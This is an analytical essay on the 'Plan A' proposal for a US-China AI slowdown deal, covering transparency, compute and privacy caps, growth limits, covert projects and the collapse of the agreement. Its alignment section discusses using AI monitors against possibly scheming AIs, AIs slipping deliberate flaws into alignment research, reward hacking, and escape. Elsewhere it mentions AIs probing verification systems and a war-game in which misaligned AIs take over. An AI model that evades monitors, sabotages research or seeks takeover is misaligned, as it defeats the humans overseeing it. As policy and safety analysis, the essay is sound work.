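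The same co-author estimated, for each option, how much progress would leak to covert projects and how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world. As before, the co-author attributed half of all progress to algorithms and data and half to training compute. Progress from compute leaks only when someone steals model weights.

| Option | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available to the public |
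|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% = 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 7% | 0% |

The co-author's table labels 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares "defended". This must be a mistake, because the totals follow only if these are the shares that leak. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the source of the three figures, labels them as leaked. If they were the shares defended, the option that locks researchers in would leak the most.

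On these estimates, moving from total to filtered transparency would cut the leak by 14 percentage points and the public's share of safety information by 50 points. Whether that is worth it depends on whether covert projects are a greater danger than bad regulation. The authors think bad regulation is the greater danger, and the co-author would accept a slowdown several years shorter in return for much better decisions. They also think it is extremely difficult to keep algorithms secret from a determined government, so they would rather discourage companies from inventing dangerous ones.

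The authors call the leak figures very rough and say they are not security experts. The totals also depend on governments' success in holding algorithms back. If 80% of progress came from algorithms and data instead of 50%, total research transparency would leak

0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 56%

and filtered transparency would leak about 38%, as much as the open option does on the co-author's assumptions. The case for openness is therefore strongest if regulators can slow algorithms, which critics of Plan A especially doubt.

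### What openness would cost

If competitors can copy a safety technique as easily as any other, a company has less reason to pay to develop it. The co-author proposes large government subsidies for alignment research. Another suggestion is to grant patents on safety techniques for varying periods and let the inventor deploy more capable models for a while. Subsidies seem better, because the patents would reward safety work with extra capability, which the governments are trying to restrain.

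Openness might also discourage research that makes a company look bad. If a company's tests showed that its model lies to users, everyone would find out, whereas under filtered transparency only the auditors and perhaps some other companies would. The authors worry that companies would put on "safety theater" instead, choosing tests that their models were likely to pass. Outsiders could buy access to the same models and run the embarrassing tests themselves, but somebody would have to pay for the tests.

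The most serious drawback is probably political. Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and might have a legal claim to compensation. The co-author suggests that governments could instead require companies to publish detailed patents, and enforce those patents for a time, so that outsiders could study a method but not freely use it. The United States would also give up much of its lead over China, and the authors expect many officials to object. The METR evaluator, who would like total transparency, thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely.

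Other critics object that openness would help the world find dangerous algorithms. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argues that AI has advanced mostly because researchers shared their ideas freely. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. The commenter would criminalize spreading advanced AI methods and let only people with security clearances learn them, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar and nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, China and the United States would each constantly have officials and researchers in the other's laboratories.

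Kokotajlo answered that limiting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. He was open to the idea if governments became willing and somebody found a way to reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could then run it secretly. The commenter conceded that this would still be terrible, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, but wanted the restrictions anyway because they would delay the discovery.

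Secrecy, then, could gain some time but would leave the dangerous method with the two most capable potential cheats. Openness has a similar weakness, because anyone could try to apply newly published techniques to models whose weights are already freely available. A commenter raised this objection to total research transparency. It exposes a serious gap in the case for transparency, since copies of those models are outside any inspected data centre.

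Another commenter noted that governments could not undo publication, and that people this unsure about the right policy should prefer one they can change later. This is a good argument for starting with filtered transparency and removing fewer details as confidence grows. The main drawback is that governments would make their first decisions, perhaps the most important ones, with less outside scrutiny. They could reduce this drawback by publishing test results and accident reports from the start and holding back only the methods that would help a covert project most.

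### How governments would decide

National regulators would compare their rules and negotiate until the rules matched. They could not easily do this if each had to keep the evidence behind its rules secret.

*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* favors using markets where possible and mentions several cap-and-trade schemes, in which governments set a total and companies trade shares of it. It acknowledges that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. Governments can divide up a stock of chips, but they can only allow or forbid a method, and they may disagree about which to do.

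The scenario illustrates this with a dispute over continual learning. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results with a model that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors find it frightening and want a ban. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts one too, and they leave the details to their regulators. Over time, the world bans whatever training practices most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

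*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half of an agreement. It says the scenario explains in detail how governments would watch each other's computers and could destroy them, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. It contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system exists so that members can reach outcomes that raw power would not have produced. Before a government made its economy vulnerable to a rival, it would want to know what rules applied when they disagreed.

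The critic also doubts that the governments with the most bargaining power would decide wisely. In the scenario, the Consortium keeps publicly available AI bad at AI research and pauses at the right moment, but nothing in its structure would make it do so. Who has a say is also unclear. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which does not fit well with decisions by a majority of nations.

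The critic suspects that the gap is no accident, since any procedure one power liked would tend to displease the other. With only two members, every disagreement is a tie, and neither would want a third country to break it.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and still thought their choice was best. He said he would welcome a better procedure and that the team might work on one later. Even if governments had to improvise case by case, he argued, they would be better off than they are now because they could see each other's research. The critic answered that the lack of structure could prevent governments from signing. Radar can show whether a rival has launched nuclear missiles, the critic said, but warnings about AI would come from experts, who are notorious for disagreeing.

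Kokotajlo is right that informed bargaining is better than uninformed bargaining. But his reply concerns a deal that already exists. The critic is more convincing on whether anyone would agree to the deal, which is the critic's strongest point.

Leaving the hard cases to presidents also assumes that they have time for them. In the imagined case of the Indian company that quietly made its model smarter, other companies copy the technique. A month later, tests suggest that models trained with it may be more inclined to scheme against their developers. The American agency takes another month to alert the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East and a speech. He then has to convince other leaders that he would go to war over a test score, although the last time a worrying score rose, everyone objected and then let it go. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for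 safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two leaders also start from different positions.

### What a procedure would have to settle

A procedure would have to specify who can propose a ban. If only governments can, a scientist who notices a danger in the public logs would need an official to take it up. If anyone can, regulators might spend their time on frivolous complaints. One compromise would be to let any member government bring a case if it named a particular method and a danger from a list agreed in advance. In a case against continual learning, for example, the danger would be that a model could gain new abilities after its safety tests.

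Open research would give both sides the same evidence, but they could still disagree about it, as the regulators do in the 2031 story. Agreeing beforehand on who has to prove what would help. If the objecting government had to prove that a method was dangerous, most new methods would go ahead, because nobody can show how a system will behave before studying it. If the company had to show that its safety case still held, it could not use continual learning until it found a new way to make that case. Under either rule, the regulators might have settled the dispute without a call between presidents.

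The governments would also need to stop companies from copying a disputed method while regulators argued, as companies do in the Indian story. An automatic freeze in every declared data centre would prevent this, but a covert project could still get the idea because the research would already be public. To prevent that, governments would have to delay publishing some results, which would be an exception to total research transparency.

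Voting is harder to arrange. Washington and Beijing could ask a panel from other countries to answer narrow questions of fact, such as whether a model still passed its safety tests after a month of learning on the job, and decide on a ban themselves. The presidents would then have less to argue about, but either could still reject the panel's answer. The World Trade Organization has had similar trouble despite its detailed procedures. Its appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

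If neither government can outvote the other, the outcome of many of the hardest cases would depend on what happens by default when they disagree. A 90-day freeze on a method could expire unless both governments extend it, but then either one could get a dangerous method approved by waiting. The freeze could instead continue until both agree to lift it, which would let either one block a method indefinitely. The second rule is safer, but a government could abuse it to hold up whatever its rival was best at. Limiting how many freezes each side could have in force at once would reduce the abuse, since a government that used them all on commercial rivalry would have none left for a method it seriously feared.

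## What AI may be used for during the decade, and how the slowdown ends

Companies would go on selling their existing AI while regulators argued over new methods. Plan A restricts how companies develop models much more than what customers do with them. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that businesses could use models up to the shared capability ceiling, and that everyone in the world would have access to them. Other countries that followed the rules would also get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI.

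In the scenario, the Consortium wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research, which would make it harder for outsiders to start the intelligence explosion that the deal prohibits. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, the reverse of what they are doing now.

This rule would be hard to keep. AI research consists largely of programming, statistics and careful experiments, and customers in many other fields want AI that is good at those. A company could more easily train a model to refuse AI research than remove its ability to do it, but a determined customer could then break a research project into tasks that looked like ordinary programming.

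Plan A would bar new advanced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the ban would make it harder for terrorists to get help with biological weapons. Kokotajlo mostly expects defenders with more money and better AI to beat criminals and terrorists, but he thinks biology may be an exception because a single well-designed pathogen could be very hard to stop.

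Governments could restrict other uses as they went along. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might agree not to make AI extremely persuasive, or to have it refuse to help with political advertising. He would not ban lie detectors, which companies invent in the mid-2030s in the scenario, because a government could build them secretly despite a ban and use them to find whistleblowers among its own staff. If many companies sold them, voters could demand that politicians take the test. He admits that powerful people might still use them on everyone else.

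### Who could read what people ask

AI Futures Project would limit the promise to keep customers' conversations private by capping the number of chips worldwide that could serve customers under each of three levels of privacy.

| Privacy of customers' data | Maximum H100-equivalents worldwide | Chips per person, for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| No data retained | 100,000 | 1 for every 80,000 people |
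| Partial guarantee that no data is retained | 100 million | 1 for every 80 people |
| No such guarantee | 100 billion | More than 12 each |

The middle level would matter a great deal at first. If the world started with about 200 million H100-equivalents, as in the scenario, 100 million would be half the total at the start and 0.5% of it after hundredfold growth.

The caps probably exist because inspectors could not check private requests. Inspectors would verify declared work by rerunning recorded requests, but the data centre would have deleted the private ones. Somebody could therefore hide forbidden research among the private requests, and a cap limits how much.

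*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that taps on the data centres would make it technically easy for a government to read what people asked AI, at a time when people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. It compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop a government from leaving the agreement, but nothing similar to stop it from dropping the privacy rules while keeping the rest of the deal.

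Better equipment would only partly resolve this objection. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed would send only hashes to the inspecting country, while the operator kept the traffic. This would give customers some protection from a foreign government, but their own government could still order the operator to hand over the data.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use. He also argued that the danger of surveillance is worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. He thinks only a full halt could plausibly be less worrying.

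Other participants disagreed about how much Plan A would change. One said that the US government can already, in theory, read conversations with closed models, and that few people run a model at home. The critic answered that open weights also let a medium-sized company run AI on its own servers, or buy it from a firm that specialises in privacy. The critic argued that even people who never use these options benefit from them, as they do from strong encryption, because the government cannot treat everyone who wants privacy as a suspect. Another participant added that the government must now give a company a good reason for demanding someone's conversations, or lie about having one, and that access to the hardware would remove this obstacle.

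If all companies had equally capable models, competition might lead some to try to win customers by offering better privacy. One commenter expects European governments to set up reliable audits, since they would want to use one another's AI for state secrets. The critic doubts that foreigners would get access to anything so secure.

Kokotajlo has proposed "privacy-preserving auditing" as a technical remedy for government surveillance in general. A government would send an AI agent to examine data where it is stored. The agent would answer one permitted question, such as whether the data's owner is a terrorist, and then delete itself. This would limit what an honest government learns, but a president who wanted to be a dictator could ignore the tool and take the data.

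Kokotajlo's concession on private use seems easy to accept. A higher cap would make inspectors somewhat less certain, but governments could lower it again if somebody abused it. Open weights are different because nobody can recall them. When a commenter predicted that terrorists would engineer pandemics without the ban, Kokotajlo agreed that they probably would eventually, but said that stronger defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Relying on those defences is a big risk because they do not exist yet.

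Some critics reject the whole approach. Naam says the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz replies that the US government already does worse things for worse reasons, and that a pandemic caused by unrestricted AI would bring much harsher controls. Mowshowitz's points are good reasons to accept some restrictions, but they do not show that the privacy caps have to be so low.

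### Holding growth to one doubling a year

In the scenario, AI makes the economy grow so fast that governments decide to slow it down. According to Kokotajlo, AIs and robots amount to a second population of workers, which could double once or twice a year because factories can build chips and robots that quickly. At first this population is too small to matter much, but once it outnumbers people, the whole economy grows nearly as fast as the AI population.

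A simple example shows how suddenly this could happen. Suppose AI workers start at 1% of the human workforce, double every year, and each produce as much as a person. They add about 1% to output in the first year. After seven doublings there are 1.28 of them for every human worker, and over the following year the economy grows by

(1 + 2.56) ÷ (1 + 1.28) − 1 ≈ 56%

Three years later the rate is 91%.

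In the scenario, growth is about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. According to a footnote quoted by a reader below AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That averages 70% a year (1.7¹⁰ ≈ 200).

Governments would use a cap-and-trade system to aim for about one economic doubling a year. They cannot set the growth rate directly, so they would cap the total compute and robots, which produce growth, and let companies trade the permits. The target fits the plan's path for compute, which at most doubles each year from 2034. Kokotajlo says the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles. In the scenario, governments add it because they fear that faster growth would be destabilising.

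Alexander gives an example of what they might fear. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, then after ten years the American economy would have gained on China's by a factor of

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

and the United States could easily crush its rival. A shared limit would prevent this only if it held both countries to similar rates.

The countries in the agreement would also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they could all monitor. Alexander's main reason is that the technology that cures cancer could also help someone make a biological weapon. The zones would also keep enormous automated factories away from people's homes.

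The permits would raise a great deal of money, which the government would pay out as a citizen's dividend. According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The second figure is hard to believe even if the rest of the forecast is right, because it is 64 times the first. If the growth cap already applied, the economy would have grown at most fourfold in those two years, so the dividend's share of it would have to grow sixteenfold.

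Kokotajlo thinks people would be happy about the wealth but would find the period bewildering and scary. Society would change much faster than anyone is used to, but more slowly than the AIs could think, because people would still have to make up their own minds.

### Economists' doubts

Many economists doubt that growth will be nearly this fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some questioned whether a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which has no precedent. Some pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI would add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Plan A's 85% is nearly three times the top of that range. Pethokoukis (2026), an enthusiast for growth, finds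 the scenario's economic argument weak in *Superintelligence soon*, even for readers who accept the technological one.

Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. If a job has ten steps of equal length and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the job gets only ten times faster, however good the AI is. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper in which the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat such "weak links" as a serious constraint. They suggest that output will be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

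But the result changes if AI can do all ten steps. Pascual Restrepo, an economist on an advisory council at Anthropic, has studied that case. As compute expands in his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, growth comes to depend on how fast compute grows, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Plan A predicts that AI and robots will eventually do nearly everything, so Restrepo's model suits the late 2030s of its scenario better than Jones and Tonetti's does. The early 2030s are harder to defend, because the scenario has 85% growth in 2032–33, before AI matches top experts in essentially every profession. People would still be doing some of the steps then, so the economists' bottlenecks should still slow growth.

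The agreement could work without this growth. Mowshowitz also finds the projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller. If the economy grew by only 5% a year, a limit of one doubling a year would never apply. But the government would have much less money for a dividend, and many people might still lose their jobs.

### Putting AIs to work on alignment

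During the pause, companies would put huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment. People would not fully trust these AIs at first, and the authors do not think full trust would be necessary.

Alexander expects the AIs to be somewhat misaligned, as today's are, but perhaps not so badly that they would always work against people. He thinks AIs may gradually become less aligned on the way to superintelligence, as they get better at scheming and gain more unusual options, and expert-level AIs would be only partway to that point. He would not rely on the misalignment being this mild, so the safety case rests mainly on control.

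AIs from other companies would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Other AIs would try to get past the monitors, and engineers would fix each weakness this exposed. Researchers would also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under very strict containment, to learn what such systems could do.

Kokotajlo thinks control can work for tasks at human level because a human expert can look at the task and say what the AI should have done. Alignment research may be an exception, because a plan for aligning a superintelligence could contain a mistake that nobody notices for years, and a misaligned AI could put one there deliberately. The monitors might also share blind spots. Using several companies' AIs helps most if the companies train them differently, but the companies could all copy the same methods under total research transparency.

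So the AIs' early work would go into making AIs more trustworthy. Kokotajlo gives an example of companies accidentally teaching models bad habits. Some of the coding exercises they use for training cannot be solved as intended, so a model can earn a reward only by cheating. Companies try to remove these exercises, but removing every one is not their highest priority in a race. With more time, they could clean up the data, change the training and see how the model's behaviour changed. They could also redesign models to rely more on reasoning that people can read.

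Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this, with huge investment, would produce AIs he calls non-robustly aligned. Such an AI would be honest as far as anyone could tell, and researchers could explain how its training had made it so. They could not prove that it would stay honest in untested situations, or that any AI it designed would be honest too. But it would be trying to help, and a vast number of such AIs could look for a more robust solution. They might develop new mathematics for proving how an AI will behave, or design systems that are no longer purely neural networks.

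At a hundred times human speed, each AI could do 500 years of thinking in five years. One co-author estimates that the problem needs hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. Five years might therefore be enough, but with little margin, since experiments would not speed up as much. Alexander's much larger figure, tens of billions of researcher-years, counts AIs working in parallel, which helps less when each discovery depends on the one before.

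According to Kokotajlo, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail earlier, when officials approve AIs that only seem to be aligned. If that happened, the huge workforce would make matters worse by producing a lot of convincing research that nobody should trust. Kokotajlo thinks researchers would probably succeed if governments carried out Plan A really well. Because he thinks governments are unlikely to do that, he doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment in time.

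There is also some disagreement about how to treat the AIs. Alexander says people should be prepared to trade with any that escape or come close to escaping. Mowshowitz warns against plans that seem to reward misaligned AIs more than aligned ones. John Wittle, a reader he quotes, objects that people in the scenario treat the AIs as hostile until the end and still expect them to cooperate.

### What must be shown before the pause ends

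Alexander treats giving AI some powers as separate from building superintelligence. People would give expert-level AIs what he calls the sovereignty layer of government once they were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned. Presidents would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. He thinks aligned AIs should have this power because they could prevent the disasters that make a long delay risky, such as nuclear war or the collapse of the agreement.

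Building superintelligence would require stronger evidence, because a method that works on an AI at expert level might fail on a much smarter one. In the scenario, the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover in 2040, but Alexander says it happens that soon only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

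People would also have to decide what the AIs should value and how far they should obey governments. Alexander expects each country either to choose values for its own AIs or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle conflicts by bargaining with one another.

Kokotajlo hopes for a proof, or something close to one, that the AIs will always behave as intended. Without that, people might rely on a chain of trust, in which a very trustworthy AI designs a better successor, which designs the next. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that anyone would be confident enough by then, and says governments could keep extending the pause if they were not.

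Governments could extend the slowdown only while the agreement lasted. Kokotajlo would pause for longer if alignment was going badly, if society was in chaos, or if the deal looked stable. If alignment looked very good and the next American administration had already signalled that it would not continue the pause, he thinks going faster might be better. That may be the best choice then, but governments might be lifting the ceiling partly because the deal was failing. One co-author estimates a 50% chance of serious breakdown over ten years, so this situation would not be rare.

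Alexander's post is inconsistent about how long the pause would last. He writes that from the mid-2030s people would spend about ten years using expert-level AIs to solve alignment, which would take them to the mid-2040s, but he also puts the handover around 2040. The scenario's dates likewise leave only about five years.

### How quickly to hand over power

Richard Ngo would prefer a far slower handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over power to them in 2040. Ngo thinks most people could not understand and consent to the change that quickly. He also worries that internationally coordinated regulators would run the process, because he thinks the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal is signed, because the right pace depends on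 how research goes and what voters want.

Mowshowitz says that he and the authors would also like a slower handover, but that a story like this needs dates. If so, they disagree with Ngo more about what governments could manage before the agreement collapsed than about what would be best. Ngo's objection about consent still matters, because a proof that convinced every expert would not give voters more time to decide.

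Governments could slow the handover by giving AIs one power at a time and keeping the right to take it back. The nuclear veto would be a difficult place to start. A veto that a president can cancel will not stop a president who is determined to launch, so it gives full protection only once nobody can withdraw it. Mowshowitz points out that people would have no leverage over the AIs after the handover, so they could not correct a mistake about whether the AIs were aligned.

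## Secret projects and the collapse of the agreement

The agreement would have to survive for a decade before governments could hand any power to AI in 2040. In that time, a covert project could overtake the AI in the declared data centres, or governments could openly stop complying and start racing again. One of Plan A's co-authors puts the risk from covert projects at about 20%, compared with 50% for a serious breakdown of the agreement. The co-author expects the outcomes from covert projects to be only about 1.3 times as bad, so breakdown is still the bigger danger.

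### How much China could hide

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is the median estimate, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%. It assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. A covert American project could probably hide about as much, though the team studied that case less closely. Either government might also decide not to try.

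Alexander's figures on Astral Codex Ten, 98.5% of chips traced and 1.5% hidden, look different. He applies the percentage first to all the world's chips and later to China's alone. If the world has 300 million H100-equivalents and China owns 8% of them, the two readings give

1.5% of the world's chips = 4.5 million

1.5% of China's chips = 360,000

The larger number is just above the top of the team's range, and the smaller one is near the bottom. The team's estimates are shares of the world's compute, so Alexander's 1.5% makes most sense as a worst case for the whole world, about three times the median. If so, he is too optimistic when he says the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China hid 1.5 million of its 24 million chips, American inspectors would see about 94% of the total, and in the worst case about 81%.

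### Why a project that small should be slow

The Chinese covert project in the scenario has 0.25% of the world's compute. Roughly half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the project has about 1/200 of the research compute. By Kokotajlo's square-root rule, it would be slower by a factor of

√200 ≈ 14

and would need about 14 years for what everyone else could do in one. At the signing, the leading companies are about a year away from superintelligence. The team's own model has more parts than this, but the simple rule shows roughly where its estimate of more than a decade comes from.

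| Share of the world's compute hidden | H100-equivalents, if the world has 300 million | Fraction of the world's research compute | Years needed for one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1/500 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 million | 1/100 | 10 |
| 1.4% | 4.2 million | 1/36 | 6 |

The rule gives at most six years, whereas Alexander reports that even the worst case would take more than a decade. Six years could be an underestimate, because a covert project would also have fewer researchers, and its chips would wear out. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement understood that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project with 1.5 million chips would need about 300,000 new ones a year to stay the same size, while inspectors were counting every chip that left the factories.

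On the other hand, the times in the table could be too long. They compare the covert project with the whole world's research compute, but rival companies split that compute and repeat much of each other's work. One estimate mentioned earlier gives a covert project about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the same rule, the project would be only five or six times slower. It could also save years of work by reading everyone else's research.

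Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears a fast covert project should fear an open race even more. He told 80,000 Hours that if hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in perhaps a few months, because they have so many more chips. He is right to link the two fears, but his argument supports some kind of slowdown and doesn't make Plan A any safer if small projects are fast.

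### How a covert project could still overtake

The co-author's 20% figure includes cases in which a covert project never gets ahead but comes close enough that other governments react, presumably by speeding up. That makes it easier to reconcile with a project that needs a decade or more, since the agreement is supposed to last about a decade. Kokotajlo thinks hidden chips would pose little threat for a couple of years, but says that over decades they could do "all sorts of things".

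Governments could respond by raising the capability ceiling for everyone, so that legal AI stayed ahead. Kokotajlo warns against doing this too quickly, because a covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from the legal ones and would speed up along with them. Raising the ceiling during the planned five-year pause would also mean abandoning the plan. If the pause held, legal AI would not advance while the covert project caught up, and on the table's median figure the project would be nearing superintelligence just as the pause ended.

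The project might not need many chips of its own by then. A participant in the announcement's discussion argued that if a covert project built a smarter AI than anyone else had, the AI could help its owners seize a few percent of the legal compute and connect it to the robots and drones that Plan A's economy would have produced. If the world's stock had grown a hundredfold, to 30 billion H100-equivalents, 3% would be 900 million, or 600 times what the project started with. In a world with few chips and robots, the same AI would first need a large industrial build-out, which other countries would probably notice. Growth in legal compute therefore makes a covert project relatively weaker while it is hidden, but increases how much it could seize if it succeeds.

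The participant who proposed destroying the chip factories expected governments that frightened of AI to avoid covert projects, and gave spies a better than 70% chance of discovering one. Another participant replied that fear would not remove the temptation, because each country could still gain power from an AI slightly more capable than the treaty allowed. If both thought AI was very dangerous, this participant argued, they would agree on a lower ceiling and then cheat on that one. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour. The objection seems stronger, since Plan A is supposed to work between governments that do not trust each other at all.

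### Destroying the new data centres

Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the agreement could break down openly: a country starts an intelligence explosion and ignores everyone's protests, a country stops letting others see into its data centres, or a war starts over something unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan. Such a war could end the agreement even if both sides had kept every rule about AI. Larsen adds the example of a new president who wants to reverse everything the last one did. Other governments would notice most of these quickly.

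The AI Futures Project has also run about a hundred role-playing exercises. In roughly ten, the players began with an informal agreement between Washington and Beijing to do something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the rest. In about two of the ten, however, players capped compute without making research transparent and made little progress on alignment in several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Ten games run by the group that wrote the plan are weak evidence about how likely these outcomes are. They are more useful as a warning that an agreement can fail because of an election, even if nobody has cheated.

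If the race did resume, the compute overhang would speed it up. Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which works like this:

1. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China. China builds its own in Canada, beside the United States.
2. The new chips work only as long as they keep receiving codes from the rival country. American chips need codes from China, and Chinese chips need codes from the United States.
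3. If the deal breaks down, each government stops sending codes and moves to take over the other's data centres.
4. The staff destroy their own chips before they leave, so that the rival cannot use them.
5. Both countries fall back on protected reserves of chips, which they agreed on when they signed the deal.

The codes and the locations serve the same purpose. Kokotajlo says either might be enough, but recommends both. Some politicians would distrust the codes because somebody might find a way around them, while others would think it absurd to build American data centres in Mongolia.

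Building data centres abroad is supposed to make a world war less likely. To destroy data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, China would have to fire missiles at the American mainland. But the United States could not realistically defend a site in Mongolia against China, so its best option would be to destroy its own chips and withdraw. A site further from the rival would be worse, because its owner might fight for it and win, or the rival might decide that destroying it was not worth the trouble.

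Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that destroying the data centres would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories could soon replace the chips, and one that kept billions of robots could soon replace the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival could also destroy. He says these zones and the data centres would make up the vast majority of the physical economy by the late 2030s.

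### What the reserves would restore

The reserves are meant to return each country to roughly the compute it had before the deal. Davidson gives the planned shares for 2040. The last column below assumes that the world's compute has grown ten-thousandfold and that the reserves equal the stock before the deal.

| | Share of world compute in 2040 | Share of the reserves | Compute in 2040 compared with reserves |
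|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | about 4,400 times as much |
| China | 20% | 8% | 25,000 times as much |
| Others | 45% | 12% | 37,500 times as much |

In 2040 the United States would have 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75 times as much compute as China. After a breakdown it would have 80 ÷ 8 = 10 times as much. Romeo Dean expects about the same tenfold gap by 2029 if there is no deal. He told Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that the United States now has five or six times as much AI compute as China, and that American export controls will help widen the gap.

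Everyone would lose almost all their compute in a breakdown, but China would lose far more of its position relative to the United States. The United States would therefore have less to fear from a breakdown than China would, and China would have a reason not to enforce the deal when the United States breaks it. Dividing the reserves more evenly would reduce this problem, but the United States would then lose part of its present lead whenever the deal ended, which it would be unlikely to accept.

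Larsen said in the same podcast that a failed deal should leave the world at least as well off as if nobody had tried one. Reserves could achieve that for chips, but not for knowledge. Engineers would still know every algorithm published during the slowdown, including the banned ones, and how to make better chips. Some of this knowledge would be about safety, and one co-author suggests adding to it by including in the reserves models that are safe but expensive to run, along with large numbers of chips that have those models built in and cannot run anything else. This is a clever idea because such chips would be of little use in a race, though a government could still build ordinary ones.

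### Noticing in time

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation fast enough. He estimates that an intelligence explosion in the late 2030s might take less than a day, so a delay of several days could be too long. Even if inspectors caught it halfway, the cheating country might already have copied its new models and methods to somewhere safe, and it would then start the next race with a lead that nobody could take away. Davidson also worries that a cheating government could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the verification system. He suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but admits this is hard because the people who strengthen the system also have to study its weaknesses.

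Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency. If auditors visited once a month, a company could work unobserved between visits. Even permanent auditors might accept a false explanation, because it can take an expert to see that apparently harmless alignment research is really training a dangerous system. If research logs were public, rival companies and governments could notice dangerous work as it happened.

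That would probably work well against a company that openly pushed the rules too far, but it would be much less useful against a government that had tampered with the logs, which is the case Davidson has in mind. Experts could also disagree about what genuine logs meant, and a government that waited for them to agree would lose much of the time it needed.

### Acting in time

A country that planned to break the agreement could prepare to defend its data centres. It might fly in troops, or secretly disable the mechanism that stops its chips when the codes stop arriving. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres and from anywhere near the host country. This should be easier to verify than most of Plan A's rules, since a large military force is hard to hide.

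Other countries would be harder to fit into the arrangement. They would own 45% of the world's compute in 2040, more than either the United States or China. If Europe had caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to rely on China, its main rival, to destroy the rest. China and Europe could even start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States might be unable to stop them.

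Kokotajlo expects long negotiations over which countries would have the power to destroy which data centres. He would give that power to the major powers, because they might not comply otherwise, but probably not to North Korea. He isn't very worried about this issue, though he thinks a deal could plausibly fall through over it. Each additional country with that power would make it harder to get away with cheating, but it could also destroy a data centre for a bad reason.

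### Being willing to do it

Davidson is most concerned that governments would be able to destroy the compute but would choose not to. Fear of retaliation keeps the United States from launching nuclear weapons at Russia, but under Plan A it would protect a country that cheated. If the United States broke the agreement, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own, which it could keep by doing nothing or by joining the race.

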